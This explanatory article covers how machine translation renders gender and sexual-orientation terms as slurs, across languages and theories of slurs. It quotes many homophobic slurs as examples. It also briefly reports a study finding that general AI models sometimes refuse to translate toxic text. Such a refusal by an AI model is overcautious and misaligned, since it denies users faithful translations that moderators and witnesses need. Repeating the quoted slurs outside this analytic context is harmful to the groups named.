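# Identity terms mistranslated into toxic words: gender and sexual-orientation vocabulary across languages

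## Machine translation and added toxicity

Some machine translation errors are harmless, while others change the meaning in ways that can hurt people. One harmful error involves identity terms, the words that name a social group or a person's membership of it. A writer may use "lesbian" or "queer" without intending an insult, but the translation contains one. Users encountered this error years before researchers measured it at scale.

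In January 2015 Andre Banks, executive director of the gay-rights campaign group All Out, typed "gay" into Google Translate and found several slurs among the suggested synonyms, according to East Idaho News' *Google Translate Gets Rid of Gay Slurs* (2015). All Out's screenshot in HuffPost's *Google Apologizes After Translate Offers Anti-Gay Slurs As Suggested Translations* showed the slurs "poof" and "faggot" among the English suggestions for the Spanish "el homosexual". The Russian word for "gay" produced seven English suggestions, including "sodomite", according to PinkNews' *Google apologises for translating ‘gay’ as faggot, fairy, and pansy boy*.

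All Out complained publicly on 24 January, and its petition drew about 50,000 signatures in less than a day. Google apologised, said it was fixing the results, and explained, "Our systems produce translations automatically based on existing translations on the web". Other outlets reported a complete fix by 26 January, but PinkNews checked and still found the fault in some languages.

Press reports disagree about the direction of translation. Business Insider's *Google Apologizes After Its Translator Produced Homophobic Slurs For The Word 'Gay'* (2015) reported that the slurs appeared when users translated out of English, and Barbato's *Google Translate Removes Gay Slurs From App* described offensive terms in foreign languages. HuffPost described translation into English. But every offending word they list is English, so the tool cannot have been producing Spanish or French insults.

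The layout of the page probably explains the confusion. In 2012 Google had added "reverse translations" to its dictionary entries. DeNero and Jiang (2012) explained in *A Smarter Dictionary for Translation* that each suggested translation now came with its most frequent translations back into the original language. A reader who looked up "love" could see that the Spanish "querido" led back to "darling" and "afición" to "hobby". Someone who translated "gay" into Spanish would therefore have seen an acceptable Spanish noun with slurs among the English words beside it. The Russian case was simpler, since the user asked for English and got the slurs as translations. In both cases the slurs came from translating into English, even when the user was translating from English.

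An older case did involve translation from English. PinkNews' *Google vows to change derogatory gay translation* (2006) reports that Google's tool translated "gay" into the Arabic "luti", a word derived from the story of Lot and close in meaning to "sodomite". Ali Asali, who ran a gay website for the Middle East, said that people did not use the word as street abuse but that it was still inappropriate. Sherif Iskander, a Google manager, explained that the tool compared United Nations documents in two languages and used online dictionaries for words missing from those documents. He blamed the dictionaries for most of the trouble.

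### How a translation system chooses words

Translation systems learn from parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations, such as the United Nations documents. The older method, phrase-based translation, stored short phrases with their likely translations. Google removed it from its cloud service only in August 2021, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes*. It has been replaced by neural translation, which works in steps.

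The program first cuts the source sentence into words or pieces of words and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers by which the model represents it. One part of the model, the encoder, then adjusts each list in the light of the others, so that the numbers for "queer" differ between "a queer parent" and "a queer noise". A second part, the decoder, produces the translation one piece at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each piece in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the pieces it has already produced. For a source *x* and a translation made of the pieces *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

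P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*)

Training adjusts the model to assign higher probabilities to the human translations in the parallel text. When translating, the program searches for a high-scoring sequence.

Suppose the source is "My sister is a lesbian", and the decoder has already produced the French for "My sister is a". It might assign a probability of 0.55 to the neutral French noun and 0.30 to a slur for lesbians (these figures are invented), with the rest spread over other words. The program would normally output the neutral noun. If the figures were 0.40 and 0.45, it would normally output the slur, because nothing in the formula measures offence. Each probability also depends on the pieces already produced, so the output can drift away from the source altogether. Researchers call output that corresponds to nothing in the source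 a hallucination.

A general language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, usually has no separate encoder. The instruction to translate, the source sentence and the unfinished translation form a single string of text, which the model continues. The probabilities work in the same way, but a dedicated system learns mainly from sentence pairs, while a general model learns mostly from ordinary text and then from examples of following instructions.

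In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built one system of each of the two designs from the same language model, Llama 3, to cover about 1,600 languages. Their specialised models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. They also found that general models can often interpret a poorly supported language but fail to write it.

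Developers train many general-purpose models to avoid harmful content. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxicity detection across languages, found that such models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. The study also reports fewer refusals after further training on translation.

Google Translate now uses Google's general model, Gemini, to translate text between English and nearly 20 languages, and one stated aim is to handle idioms and slang. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) dates this change to December 2025 and describes a later update that adds alternative phrasings with notes on tone. The 2015 screenshots are therefore poor evidence of what Google Translate produces today.

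### Toxicity, added and deleted

Researchers classify these insults as toxicity, which they define in more than one way. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a translation system for 200 languages, defines toxic language by its effect, as language that provokes offence and bad feeling. Most of the work on translation errors uses the term more narrowly, for profanity or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse. Researchers identify it using a word list, a classifier (a trained model that scores sentences) or a person's judgement.

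Whether a sentence counts as toxic depends on the detection method. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used English test sentences that included some of the form "I hate" followed by the name of a group. Its word list detected no toxicity in any of the English sentences, so this method does not count hatred expressed in polite words as toxic.

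Added toxicity is toxicity in a translation that was not in the source sentence, but papers define its scope differently. *Seamless* (2023), a report on speech translation, reserves the term for cases where the input contained nothing toxic, whereas *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) counts any output with more toxicity than the input. If a source sentence already contains a swear word aimed at "those lesbians" and the translation replaces the noun with a slur, only the second definition counts the slur as added toxicity.

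Machine translation can add toxicity through mistranslation or hallucination, and the 2022 study has an example of each. "Gangly" was mistranslated into Catalan as "malparit", a term of abuse close to "bastard". The French translation of "I love being chubby" included a hallucinated noun, "chatte", which means a female cat and, vulgarly, the female genitals. No word in the English sentence corresponds to it.

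A wider category comes from Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*. A critical error, in their sense, is a drastic change of meaning that can mislead and may have consequences for someone's health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or money. They extended an earlier list of five categories to seven:

- toxicity
- health and safety risks
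- named entities, such as people and organisations
- sentiment or negation
- numbers, dates and units
- instructions
- other critical changes of meaning

The first category, "deviation in toxicity", covers toxicity that a translation adds, deletes, turns into different words or leaves untranslated.

Deleted toxicity is toxicity in the source sentence that is missing from the translation. Al Sharou and Specia tested machine translation on an abusive English message that addressed its target as "Homo", a clipped form used as an insult for gay men. Systran translated the word into Arabic as "human". A moderator reading only the Arabic would have missed the homophobia. *ReSeTOX* (2023), which presents a method for reducing added toxicity, treats both adding and deleting toxicity as serious mistakes when a translation is meant to be faithful to the source.

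A faithful translation of an insult is not an error. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* instructs annotators to mark nothing if the translation preserves toxic words from the source. The instructions also treat the wrong level of formality as a matter of style, not a critical error. The examples do class a slur in place of a neutral identity term as critical, even though both words can name the same people. In one example, the translation of an affectionate sentence to a "black momma" has a racist slur in place of "black".

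Four invented pairs show how the categories differ. The second column gives each translation put back into English. "Dyke" is an insult for lesbians that some lesbians also use for themselves.

| Source sentence | Translation, put back into English | Category |
|---|---|---|
| My sister is a lesbian. | My sister is a dyke. | Added toxicity |
| The guard called my brother a faggot. | The guard called my brother a homosexual. | Deleted toxicity |
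| The guard called my brother a faggot. | The guard called my brother a bastard. | Deviation in toxicity: one insult has become another |
| The guard called my brother a faggot. | The guard called my brother a faggot. | Faithful translation, no error |

Every pair except the first could come from a witness statement, where the difference between the last two rows matters because only the faithful translation preserves the evidence that the guard abused the man for being gay. A program that only checks each sentence against a word list could not tell those rows apart, because in both it would find an offensive word in the source and in the translation.

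People do not always agree on how to classify errors in real translations. Al Sharou and Specia gave 100 English sentences, half of them with features that translation systems find difficult, to three translators for each of three target languages. They measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Average agreement on whether a sentence contained any critical error was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. Agreement on the type of error was lower, at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42 respectively. The Chinese figures may be too high, because Al Sharou and Specia suspected that two of the annotators had worked together.

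Later datasets have kept the toxicity category, but some use planted errors instead of natural ones. For *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) used a language model to plant mistakes in correct German translations. They created the toxic errors separately, by inserting slurs and other abuse into neutral sentences, because such models rarely generate openly toxic errors. Planted errors may be easier to find. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) trained a small model to detect critical errors of all kinds. It scored 0.94 on the planted set and 0.51 on an older set of unaltered machine translations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Inconsistent human labels in the older set could explain part of that gap.

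### Who is affected

A toxic mistranslation most obviously harms the person the sentence describes. The offending word need not be profane, so a list of swear words might well omit it. *Google, do not support homophobia in Russia!* (2021), a petition, objected that Google Translate rendered "homosexual" as "гомосексуалист" ("homosexualist"), which the petitioners believe implies that homosexuality is an illness. They asked for "гомосексуал" instead.

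Readers can also learn the word and repeat it. In 2015, All Out complained that people learning English would pick up "hateful insults instead of neutral language". Neowin's *Google apologizes for homophobic slurs in its translator* points out that Google had not even marked the more vulgar terms as slang, so learners had little warning.

A mistranslation also affects the speaker, who appears to have used a word they never chose. In 2014 Global Voices reported on an unofficial English translation of a Russian foreign ministry report that used a homophobic slur for the Russian phrase meaning "people with non-traditional orientation". Nothing shows that a machine produced the translation, but commentators held the ministry responsible for the slur. Most private users are less able to catch such errors than a ministry, because they cannot read the language their words are translated into. Al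 Sharou and Specia recount that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker in 2017 after machine translation turned "good morning", which he had written in Arabic on social media, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

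## Identity terms, slurs and reclaimed words

Researchers can count added insults only if they know which words are insults, and identity terms make that difficult. The same word may be abuse from one speaker and an ordinary self-description from another. Three more definitions cover most cases:

- A slur is a word that conventionally insults people for belonging to a group.
- A neutral counterpart is a word that picks out the same group as a slur without the insult.
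- A reclaimed word is a former or current slur that members of the targeted group use for themselves without contempt.

Identity terms and slurs overlap. A slur for lesbians, for example, is also an identity term because it names the group. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) mentions groups defined by race, ethnicity, origin, religion, gender, sexual orientation and ideology.

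The use of "slur" for a kind of word is fairly recent. *The Social Life of Slurs* (Nunberg, 2016) reports that "racial slur" appeared only 17 times before 1960 in a large collection of newspapers and magazines, and mostly referred to insulting remarks rather than particular words. In the 1980s it appeared 2,015 times. Nunberg links the change to a newer principle that each group should decide what others call it.

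Scholars disagree about which gendered insults count as slurs. *Slurring Words* (Anderson and Lepore, 2011) leaves out "moron", which insults a person but not a group, and counts "bitch" as a slur for women. Nunberg argues that "bitch" in standard English applies only to women with supposedly unpleasant qualities, so the judgement is part of its meaning. He tests whether a word's meaning includes a judgement by stating that judgement openly. "Toadies are obsequious" sounds redundant, but a bigot who calls a group by a slur and adds that its members are despicable does not seem to repeat himself. Nunberg accepts that "bitch" works as a slur when some hip-hop speakers use it for any woman.

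### Testing the definitions

"Lesbian" is the easiest case. It is an identity term and the neutral counterpart of "dyke". A hostile speaker can say it with contempt, but Anderson and Lepore point out that bigots also attach bad associations to neutral words, and this does not make the words offensive.

"Gay" is the neutral counterpart of several slurs, but it can also be a reclaimed word. *Inflammatory Content* (Hom, 2025) treats it as one that the gay community deliberately let everyone else use. Some speakers also use it for anything they dislike, which is an insult even when nobody in the conversation is gay.

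"Homosexual" has lost some of its neutrality without becoming a clear slur. Karl-Maria Kertbeny, a campaigner against Prussia's law on sex between men, put the German form into print in 1869. Anderson and Lepore still used "homosexuals" as their neutral term in a 2011 paper about offensive words. GLAAD, an American media-monitoring group, advises journalists to avoid "homosexual" because of its clinical history. Nunberg describes a similar split over "Oriental" and "cripple", which a shrinking number of speakers consider respectful. In an example from *Contested Slurs*, a woman praises the work ethic of "Orientals" and, when a listener objects, insists that there is nothing bad about the word.

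"Transsexual" and "transgender" also differ in what they denote. "Transsexual" came from medicine and usually means someone who has changed their body through medical treatment, or wants to. "Transgender" covers more people. Some people prefer to be called "transsexual" and others reject the word, so a translator who swaps the two terms may change both the tone and the factual meaning.

"Hermaphrodite" can be a technical term, an insult or a reclaimed word, depending on the subject and the speaker. It is the correct term for a snail that produces both eggs and sperm. Many intersex people, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of male or female, find the word inaccurate and offensive, but in the 1990s the Intersex Society of North America called its newsletter *Hermaphrodites with Attitude*.

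### The history of "queer"

In the sixteenth century "queer" meant strange, as it still does in "a queer noise". By the end of the nineteenth century some English speakers also used it for men who desired men. In an often-cited early example from 1894, the Marquess of Queensberry, whose son was Oscar Wilde's lover, wrote angrily of "Snob Queers".

The historian George Chauncey found that some New York men already called themselves "queer" in the 1910s and 1920s, partly to distinguish themselves from more effeminate men. Younger men later preferred "gay", and by the middle of the century most people heard "queer" as an insult.

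In 1990 activists in New York founded the protest group Queer Nation. A leaflet at the city's Pride march that year described "queer" as an ironic weapon to steal from homophobes. The same year, the scholar Teresa de Lauretis organised a conference titled "Queer Theory", and universities now teach the subject by that name.

All these uses of "queer" survive, and current sources classify the word in different ways. *Dehumanizing Slurs*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, lists it among familiar slurs. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) lists it as reclaimed, along with "butch".

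Denitto and Savoldi took 3,184 example sentences from Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang, each containing one of 118 queer-related terms. They dropped 1,833 because the term had an unrelated meaning and 327 because the content was harmful or vulgar. The site does not reliably show who wrote an example, so the researchers used sentence structure and tone to recognise reclaimed uses and excluded those that remained ambiguous. People with relevant expertise could not always classify a use from one sentence.

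Reclamation has also broadened the meaning of "queer". People who used it as an insult mostly meant gay men. As a self-description, it can cover anyone who is not heterosexual or whose gender differs from the one on their birth certificate. "Gay" is therefore a neutral equivalent of the insult, but it is too narrow to replace the self-description.

### Offence as part of the claim

Philosophers disagree about what makes a slur offensive, and their answers have different implications for mistranslation. In the earlier example, "My sister is a lesbian" is translated as "My sister is a dyke". Both sentences seem to describe the same woman. But "My sister is not a dyke" still insults lesbians, while a lesbian can use the word among friends without insulting anyone. A good account of slurs should explain all of this. Most of the debate concerns racial slurs, but the main arguments apply here too.

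Hom places the insult in a slur's truth-conditional content, the part of its meaning that helps determine whether a sentence is true. On a version Hom developed with Robert May, to call a woman a dyke is roughly to claim that she deserves a negative moral judgement for being a lesbian. Nobody deserves that, so the word applies to nobody, and "My sister is a dyke" is false even if she is a lesbian.

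The main argument for this view is that if the slur and its counterpart had the same content, "All lesbians are dykes" would be as necessarily true as "All lesbians are lesbians", and the bigot would know a truth that other people wrongly deny. Anderson and Lepore doubt the intuition behind this argument. They suspect that people who refuse to call the bigot's sentence true would be no more willing to assert its negation.

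They also offer a test using denial. If someone says "Your sister is a dyke" and you reply "No, she isn't", you deny that she is a lesbian but don't reject the insult. Nunberg repeats a sharper example from another philosopher, in which a Nazi camp commandant tells a war crimes tribunal that he never killed any Jews, but uses a slur in place of "Jews". If the slur applies to nobody, his statement is true and he has not committed perjury.

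Hom replies by separating assertion from predication, the mental act of sorting things by whether a description fits them. Even a negated slur makes the hearer sort people by a degrading concept and suggests that the speaker approves of sorting them that way, which explains why the denial still offends. His reply does not help with the commandant, where the problem is the truth of the sentence.

### Offence alongside the claim

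Other philosophers keep the factual claim and add a second kind of meaning. Potts (2007), in *The expressive dimension*, argues that words such as "damn" and "bastard" act directly on the conversation instead of describing anything. The theory represents an attitude as a triple ⟨*a*, I, *b*⟩, in which person *a*'s feeling towards *b* lies somewhere in the interval I, on a scale from −1 (hostile) to 1 (warm). The full interval [−1, 1] gives no information about the feeling, while an insult might narrow it to [−0.8, −0.4] (these figures are invented). On this approach, the slur in the translation would change the recorded attitude but not the description.

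Anderson and Lepore object that slurs do not behave like "damn". Removing "damn" from "the damn president" leaves a complete phrase, but removing a slur from the end of "My sister is a" leaves the sentence without the noun it needs. *Expressive modifiers & mixed expressives* (Gutzmann 2011) offers a solution by arguing, against Potts, that a single word can carry both descriptive and expressive content. *Expressive presuppositions* offers a simpler theory, in which the speaker takes an attitude for granted and makes it part of the conversation just by using the word.

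Affectionate uses are a harder problem for accounts based on the speaker's feelings. Nunberg's example is "spade", which white hipsters and hippies used for Black people in the 1950s and 1960s. The novelist Ken Kesey called it a term of endearment, and his warmth may have been sincere, but many Black people found the word condescending, and dictionaries now label it offensive.

A perspective can explain the effect of slurs better than a feeling can. Camp (2013) argues in *Slurring Perspectives* that slurs present their subject from a perspective that unprejudiced hearers want to resist but find hard to dislodge. A perspective is a habit of thinking about a group in certain ways, and it need not include any particular belief or emotion. In a later abstract in *BOOKS & Papers*, Camp writes that a speaker who uses a slur performs two coordinated acts, saying that someone belongs to a group and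 endorsing a derogatory perspective on that group. Context can make either act more prominent, which would explain why people disagree about whether sentences with slurs can be true.

Nunberg finds "perspective" too vague to distinguish between slurs for the same group, but he grants that this vagueness has the advantage of allowing for speakers who do not believe they are expressing contempt.

### Offence from rules and speakers

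Anderson and Lepore reject all explanations of why slurs offend that are based on what a slur communicates. They argue that slurs are prohibited words, and that using one offends the people who respect the prohibition. Their best evidence is that slurs can still offend when quoted. Quotation marks normally make a sentence about the word itself rather than what it means, so "'bachelor' has eight letters" is about spelling, not unmarried men. Yet newsreaders often avoid quoting slurs even when they are plainly reporting someone else's speech.

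Members of the targeted group usually decide which words to prohibit, but their attempts do not always succeed. In 1988 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson asked Americans to stop using "black". Many African Americans had good associations with the word, and his proposal failed.

The prohibition account has trouble explaining slurs used where nobody respects the prohibition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of a racial slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally, which degrades Black people although nobody present takes offence. Anderson and Lepore could answer that they are explaining offence, and that the contempt at the rally comes from the speakers. They would still need to explain why contemptuous speakers choose that word.

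Lepore has since abandoned the account and, in *Inflammatory Language*, challenges explanations based on taboo as well as those based on meaning. Lepore and Stojnić's newer theory holds that the sound or written shape of a slur triggers bad associations. Hom objects that racists have used "Monday" as a code word for a slur it does not resemble. Jeshion (2025) doubts that the theory can explain why slurs are pejorative in the first place.

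Nunberg's own explanation accounts for the rally more easily. He argues that a slur and its ordinary counterpart have the same meaning but belong to different communities. A speaker who knows the ordinary word and pointedly uses the bigots' word sides with the bigots. As he puts it, "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". This also explains why people mostly use slurs out of their targets' hearing. Teenage boys who call each other "fag", a slur for gay men, for example, are often asserting their own heterosexuality to one another.

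Nunberg treats a slur's insult as a conversational implicature, meaning that hearers infer it from the speaker's choice of word. Speakers can usually cancel an implicature, as when someone says "Some of the guests left" and adds "in fact, all of them did". Adding "but I meant nothing bad by it" does not cancel a slur's insult, so Camp concludes that the insult must be part of the word's conventional meaning. Nunberg replies that implicatures from a pointed choice of wording typically can't be cancelled.

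Diaz-Legaspe, Liu and Stainton (2019), in *Slurs and register*, agree with Camp that slurs involve a convention, but they place it in rules of use. Register is the part of a word's conventions that governs which settings it suits. It distinguishes "poop" from "excrement", and the formal Spanish "usted" from the familiar "tú". On their account, a slur is always marked "not polite" and "derogatory", and usually "slang" and "vulgar" too. Stainton and Yu (2025), in *The Meaning of Sociolinguistic Register*, use near synonyms such as "bow wow", "dog" and "canine" to discuss whether such differences are part of a word's meaning.

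The mark "derogatory" may name the insult without explaining it. Nunberg had already criticised the idea that slurs carry something like a dictionary label, because no simple label fits a word like "spade", which its users considered friendly. Diaz-Legaspe and colleagues would reply that rules of use are a familiar kind of meaning. For example, you explain "hello" by saying that English speakers use it for greeting, and the word has no further descriptive meaning. Diaz-Legaspe and colleagues also allow slurs to have other kinds of meaning besides register.

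### What the accounts require of a translator

The practical difference between the accounts is easiest to see in the mistranslation about the sister, assuming that she is in fact a lesbian.

| Source of the offence | Is "My sister is a dyke" true? | What the translator must match |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-conditional content (Hom) | No | The claim, including any prejudice built into the word |
| Expressive dimension (Potts) | Yes | The attitude that the speaker expresses |
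| Perspective (Camp) | Yes, as a claim about group membership | The way of thinking that the speaker endorses |
| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | Yes | The prohibitions that the new readers recognise |
| Speech community (Nunberg) | Yes | The kind of people who use the word |
| Register (Diaz-Legaspe and colleagues) | Yes, it seems | The word's marks for politeness and derogation |

Only Hom's account makes the mistranslation a factual error. On the other five, a translated sentence can be true and still be a mistranslation, so a reviewer who checks only the facts would miss the problem. The commandant example is a good reason to prefer those five, since a court interpreter who treated his denial as true would badly mislead the judges. Translators do not need to choose among them to see that matching a word's denotation is not enough. Diaz-Legaspe and colleagues mention translation, and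 call it a serious mistake to treat a slur and its counterpart as interchangeable.

A translator cannot make up for the difference between a slur and a neutral term by spelling out the attitude. "My sister is a lesbian and I despise lesbians" states an attitude that a slur conveys without stating, and Diaz-Legaspe and colleagues note that such paraphrases never quite satisfy speakers.

According to Anderson and Lepore's work on reported speech, if Eric says that a woman ran for president, and someone reports that "Eric said that a bitch ran for president", the reporter is responsible for the offence. A translator is in a similar position, but readers of a translation usually see only Eric's name above the sentence, so they blame him.

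The prohibition account also makes faithful translation awkward. If a witness reports a guard's homophobic insult, the translation has to include the insult, but printing it breaks the prohibition. Anderson and Lepore accept that direct quotation can attribute a slur to someone else, although it still risks offence. Quotation marks would at least show that the word is the guard's, not the witness's.

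### Reclamation and its limits in translation

*Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares two explanations of how a slur becomes a reclaimed word. In Claudia Bianchi's echoic account, speakers repeat the hostile use while making clear that they reject the attitude behind it, much as someone might say "lovely weather" ironically in a storm. This account fits the Queer Nation leaflet well, since the activists described the word as ironic, but it fits a university course title like "Queer Theory" badly, because the title isn't meant to mock homophobes.

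In Robin Jeshion's account, reclamation makes a slur polysemous by giving it a new, related meaning alongside the old one. Jeshion also distinguishes reclamation that publicly expresses pride, as with "queer", from reclamation that stays inside the group as a sign of closeness. On this account, the timetable of reclamation is explained by the newer meaning of "queer", which no longer depends on irony.

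Anderson and Lepore object that if a reclaimed slur simply had a second meaning, outsiders should be able to use it too. They compare the prohibition on a slur to a trade embargo that lets medical supplies through. On their account, gay people may call each other "queer" because the prohibition makes an exception for them. Stojnić and Lepore similarly object that neither the echoic account nor a second meaning explains why outsiders find it nearly impossible to remove doubt about their attitudes.

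Hom's answer depends on which explanation hearers find most likely. When a woman calls herself and her friends dykes, hearers wonder why she would use such a word for herself, and may recognise a protest against prejudice. When an outsider says it, they are much more likely to assume ordinary hostility. The barrier to outsiders using a reclaimed word can weaken, as it did with "gay". Hom has also heard that some Latino speakers use a reclaimed racial slur with Black friends, who accept it because those speakers have faced the same abuse.

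The two main accounts of reclamation may describe different stages. Jusińska combines them, proposing that the word's meaning changes and that this change depends on pragmatic processes such as echoing. "Queer" seems to have changed this way, though faster for some people than for others. Some older gay men who remember the word as abuse still reject it.

Translation can lose the reclaimed sense of a slur. Reclaiming a slur means echoing its hostile use, which works only if readers know that use and can tell that the speaker rejects it. Whether the word is acceptable also depends on who is speaking, which the sentence may not reveal. "I'm a dyke" identifies the speaker as a member of the group, but "She's a dyke" could come from the woman's girlfriend or from someone shouting at her in the street.

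Even a translator who knows the speaker may find no equivalent, because the other language may have a slur for lesbians that no community has reclaimed. Its readers would then have no familiar reclaimed use to help them recognise the protest. They might instead assume self-hatred or a bad joke, which Hom thinks are the first explanations hearers consider when people slur themselves.

A neutral counterpart avoids that misunderstanding but loses some of what the reclaimed word does. Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*, argues that reclaimed words help people build positive identities and mark the boundaries of their communities, and "I'm a lesbian" does this less than "I'm a dyke". Translators can also borrow the foreign word, as Italian philosophers have done with "slur" itself, for which Nunberg says Italian has no exact equivalent. A borrowed "queer" is not a local insult, but readers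 who do not know its English history will also miss its defiance.

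## Finding an equivalent in another language

"Lesbian" is easy to translate into French because "lesbienne" refers to the same women, is about as neutral, and is widely known. Few identity terms are that easy to translate. A foreign word may refer to the same people but be insulting, be polite but refer to different people, or be accurate and polite but unknown outside activist circles.

Because languages divide this vocabulary differently, a translator can face any of four situations:

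- A neutral word exists and most speakers know it, like "gay" in Spanish.
- A neutral word exists but is newer or rarer than a pejorative one, like the Persian "hamjensgara" for "gay".
- The only close equivalent is a borrowing, like "queer" in German.
- Local categories do not match the English ones. The Filipino "bakla", for example, covers people whom English speakers might call gay, bisexual or transgender.

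### "Marica" for "queer"

Costa-jussà and colleagues found that their system sometimes translated "queer" as "marica" in Spanish and Catalan. They describe "marica" as related in meaning but much more toxic.

"Marica" means a gay or effeminate man. According to *Serie Gay Slang*, from Moscas de Colores, a community site about gay slang, the word comes from the women's names María and Marica, which people used for gay men as if they were women. The site's *Palabras de Marica* argues that the insult expresses contempt for women as well as homophobia.

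Dictionaries mark the Spanish word "marica" as rude but translate it differently. SpanishDict's *marica* labels it extremely offensive and offers "fag" and "poof". Larousse's *marica* labels it derogatory but translates it as "Schwule", now an ordinary German word for a gay man. WordReference's *marica* (2025) labels it offensive and vulgar, and includes "queer", marked as pejorative, among its translations of the noun. "Marica" is therefore a fair translation of "queer" as an old-fashioned insult, but a bad one in "I am a queer parent".

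SpanishDict defines its strongest label as "taboo in all contexts", which is an exaggeration. The title *Palabras de Marica* ("a marica's words") seems to use the word as a self-description, and many Colombians call their friends "marica" much as English speakers say "dude".

"Queer" and "marica" also differ in denotation, because "marica" usually refers to a man. If a lesbian mother calls herself a queer parent, translating "queer" as "marica" both insults and misdescribes her.

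A dictionary could lead a translator to mistranslate "queer" as the Catalan "marica". Softcatalà's *Diccionari anglès-català* lists "marica" first for the noun, with no warning that it is offensive, ahead of the borrowed "queer" and "homosexual". For the adjective, it lists several words for "strange" and, in the sexual sense, only the borrowed "queer". This borrowed word is the better translation in "a queer parent", where "queer" is an adjective.

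Catalan had other neutral words. In June 2013 TERMCAT, the Catalan terminology centre, published an online vocabulary of 200 LGBT terms compiled by the translator Marta Breu, according to *El Vocabulari terminològic LGBT (lèsbic, gai, bisexual i transgènere)*. TERMCAT's entry for *gai* gives "gay" as the equivalent in Spanish, French and English. "Gai" is narrower than the modern "queer", but it is not an insult. The translation system produced a toxic word in only 24 of about 780 Catalan sentences containing "queer".

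### Neutral words that fewer people know

The Persian words "hamjensgara" and "hamjensbaz" both begin with "hamjens", meaning "same sex". The ending "-gara" means roughly "inclined towards", and "-baz" means roughly "player". ORAM's *Sexual Orientation, Gender Identity and Gender Expression* (2016), a guide in five languages for people who work with refugees, lists "hamjensgara" as a respectful word for "gay". It classes "hamjensbaz" as a derogatory word for men who seem effeminate or have relationships with men.

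ORAM describes an Iranian man who identifies as gay but calls himself "hamjensbaz", a slur, perhaps because he has never heard a respectful word in his social circle. "Gay" would suit him in an English translation. A Frenchman who proudly calls himself "pédé", or a Turkish man who calls himself "nonoş", is reclaiming a slur for gay men, and the translation should keep some of that defiance. A translator who sees only "I am" followed by a slur cannot tell whether the speaker is reclaiming the word or knows no respectful one.

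Arabic has a similar pair of words. "Mithli", the respectful word for "gay", comes from a word for "same", while "shadh" means "abnormal" or "deviant". ORAM describes a Syrian man who calls himself "shadh" because that is how he learned to understand homosexuality.

NIJC's *Arabic LGBTQ Terminology* (2021), a guide for interpreters at an American legal centre for immigrants, describes "mithli" and its feminine form, "mithliyya", as probably the most widely recognised respectful terms. But some speakers use them for anyone who breaks norms of gender or sexuality, so a client who calls herself "mithliyya" may be someone the centre's staff would call transgender. "Shadh" is similarly broad in Arabic news media, so translating it as "homosexual" can both remove the insult and narrow the meaning.

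In 2006, Google's tool translated "gay" as "luti". NIJC also lists this word among the expressions that interpreters should understand but generally not use. Speakers who claim religious authority often use it.

Arabic insults vary by country. NIJC lists "khawwal" in Egypt and "zamil" in Morocco. People use both to emasculate men who do not behave as men supposedly should. NIJC warns that no single English phrase covers their meanings, so "effeminate man" is only a rough translation. In Swahili, women use "shoga" as a friendly word for a close female friend, but people also use it for gay men, usually with contempt, so a translator has to know who is talking to whom.

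Sometimes the neutral word and the insult are forms of the same borrowed word. The Japanese "rezubian", from "lesbian", is neutral, but its two short forms, "rezu" and "bian", have the same meaning and different connotations. Many lesbians dislike "rezu", partly because of its use in pornography, though some use it for themselves. "Bian" is mainly a word lesbians use among themselves.

Persian has a similar short form, "lez", which ORAM lists as an equivalent of "dyke". The same entry includes the full form "lezbian", which ORAM also gives as the respectful word for "lesbian". Anyone who used the "dyke" entry to translate from Persian into English could turn a neutral word into a slur.

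### Borrowed words

Speakers often borrow a foreign word when their own language has nothing suitable. ORAM lists versions of "queer" in French, Turkish and Persian, and NIJC lists the Arabic "kwiir".

A borrowed word may be inoffensive but hard to understand. NIJC expects "kwiir", the Arabic borrowing of "queer", to be familiar mainly to people who know English-language LGBTQ discussions. When an interviewer uses "queer" as a broad term, NIJC suggests using the Arabic for "non-normative" instead.

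Borrowed words can also become insults. Some Arabic speakers understand the borrowed word "gay" to mean only a man who takes the passive role in sex. NIJC cites Human Rights Watch evidence that attackers have used the word to label their victims, but still considers it acceptable for an interpreter to repeat the word if clients use it for themselves.

Some borrowed identity terms come from languages other than English. Minority Azerbaijan's *Queer slang in Azerbaijan*, a community glossary, lists "qoluboy", from the Russian word for "blue", as a neutral and respectful word for a gay man. "Defka", also from Russian, is now an affectionate word for a feminine gay man in many queer circles. A translator who knew only the Russian originals might misjudge how Azerbaijani speakers use the borrowed words.

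### When the categories do not match

Some words have no exact equivalent because speakers of different languages group people differently. Gamboa and Lee (2024), in *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, had this problem when adapting WinoQueer, a set of English test sentences about stereotypes, into Filipino. WinoQueer pairs a sentence such as "He is gay and has STDs" with the same sentence about a straight person, to test which one a language model assigns a higher probability.

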